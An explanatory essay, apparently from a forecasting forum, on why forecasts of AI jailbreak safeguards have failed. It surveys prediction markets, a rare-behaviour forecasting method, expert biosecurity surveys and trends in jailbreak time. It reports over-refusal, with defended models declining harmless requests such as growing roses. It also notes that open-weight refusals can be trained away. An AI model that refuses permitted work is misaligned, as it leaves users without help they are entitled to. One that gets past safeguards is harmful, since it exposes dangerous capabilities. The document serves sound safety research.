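The clearest prediction about jailbreaks was wrong. In mid-2024, Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of the year. He cited a new method that interrupts a model's internal activations when they lead towards harmful output. By "solved" he meant roughly that a company could offer a dangerous model online and be reasonably sure that users couldn't access its dangerous abilities. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

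The probability on a play-money market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, was 4% near the deadline. In the comments, Dan Hendrycks pointed out that three models with defenses against jailbreaks had survived a public jailbreaking contest up to then. Another user replied that such models also refused harmless requests, such as how to grow roses.

Traders on a similar market did much worse. *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* shows a 51% chance that a leading open-weight model will reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection by January 2027. With a month left, that looks far too high, since a little further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. But only seven people had traded, so the 51% figure is weak evidence of expert opinion.

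The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does produce forecasts that can be proved wrong. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to get a harmful answer, then uses how the highest probabilities grow as prompts are added to predict the worst case among many more prompts. When 900 prompts were used to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This could warn a developer about failures too rare to appear in a small test. However, the method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, which will not be true when an attacker uses a new technique.

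Expert surveys cover harm more often than whether safeguards will work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

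In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the experts' median risk estimate rose to 1.25%. With protection against jailbreaks, closed model parameters and compulsory screening of DNA orders all in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about 90% of the increase. The experts judged these measures as a package, so their answers don't show how much they expected from jailbreak protection alone. The package also assumed that frontier models would stay closed, which Kimi K3 has since made less realistic.

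In the institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The US government ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 two days after the survey closed on 10 June, but they didn't count as restricting an initial release because the model was already public. The experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, or $46 billion if it is slow. Better safeguards might lower those losses, but so would better passwords or policing.

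Some forecasting questions resolved No, but similar events followed within two years. One question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked whether a major cyberattack would use language models in an important way before 2025. It resolved No, and Anthropic detected the Claude Code espionage campaign in September 2025. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three, but in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because of its hacking ability.

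### Why safeguards are harder to forecast

Capability forecasts usually concern the best model in the world. If one company stalls, another can keep the trend going, and all companies benefit from cheaper chips and better training methods. The danger from misuse depends more on the least protected model that is capable enough to help. To predict the weakest safeguards, a forecaster would have to predict how much each company will choose to spend on safeguards.

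*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) attributes improvements in safeguards to engineering effort and finds that a model's capability poorly predicts its resistance to jailbreaks. A company can also tighten or loosen a classifier within days, for commercial or political reasons that scaling laws don't cover.

Attackers also adapt, whereas a benchmark task stays the same. In the UK AI Security Institute's timed comparison, the time an attack took rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours in six months, or about 42-fold. If that trend continued for another year, an attack would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. This projection isn't credible, because one new technique could bring the time back down to minutes.

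Forecasters could still ask better questions than whether jailbreaks will be "solved". For example, they could predict how many hours the Institute's experts will need to find a universal biology jailbreak for the best- and worst-defended frontier models at the end of 2027. For the answer to be meaningful, they would have to specify the testers' access to each model and the share of harmless requests it may refuse.
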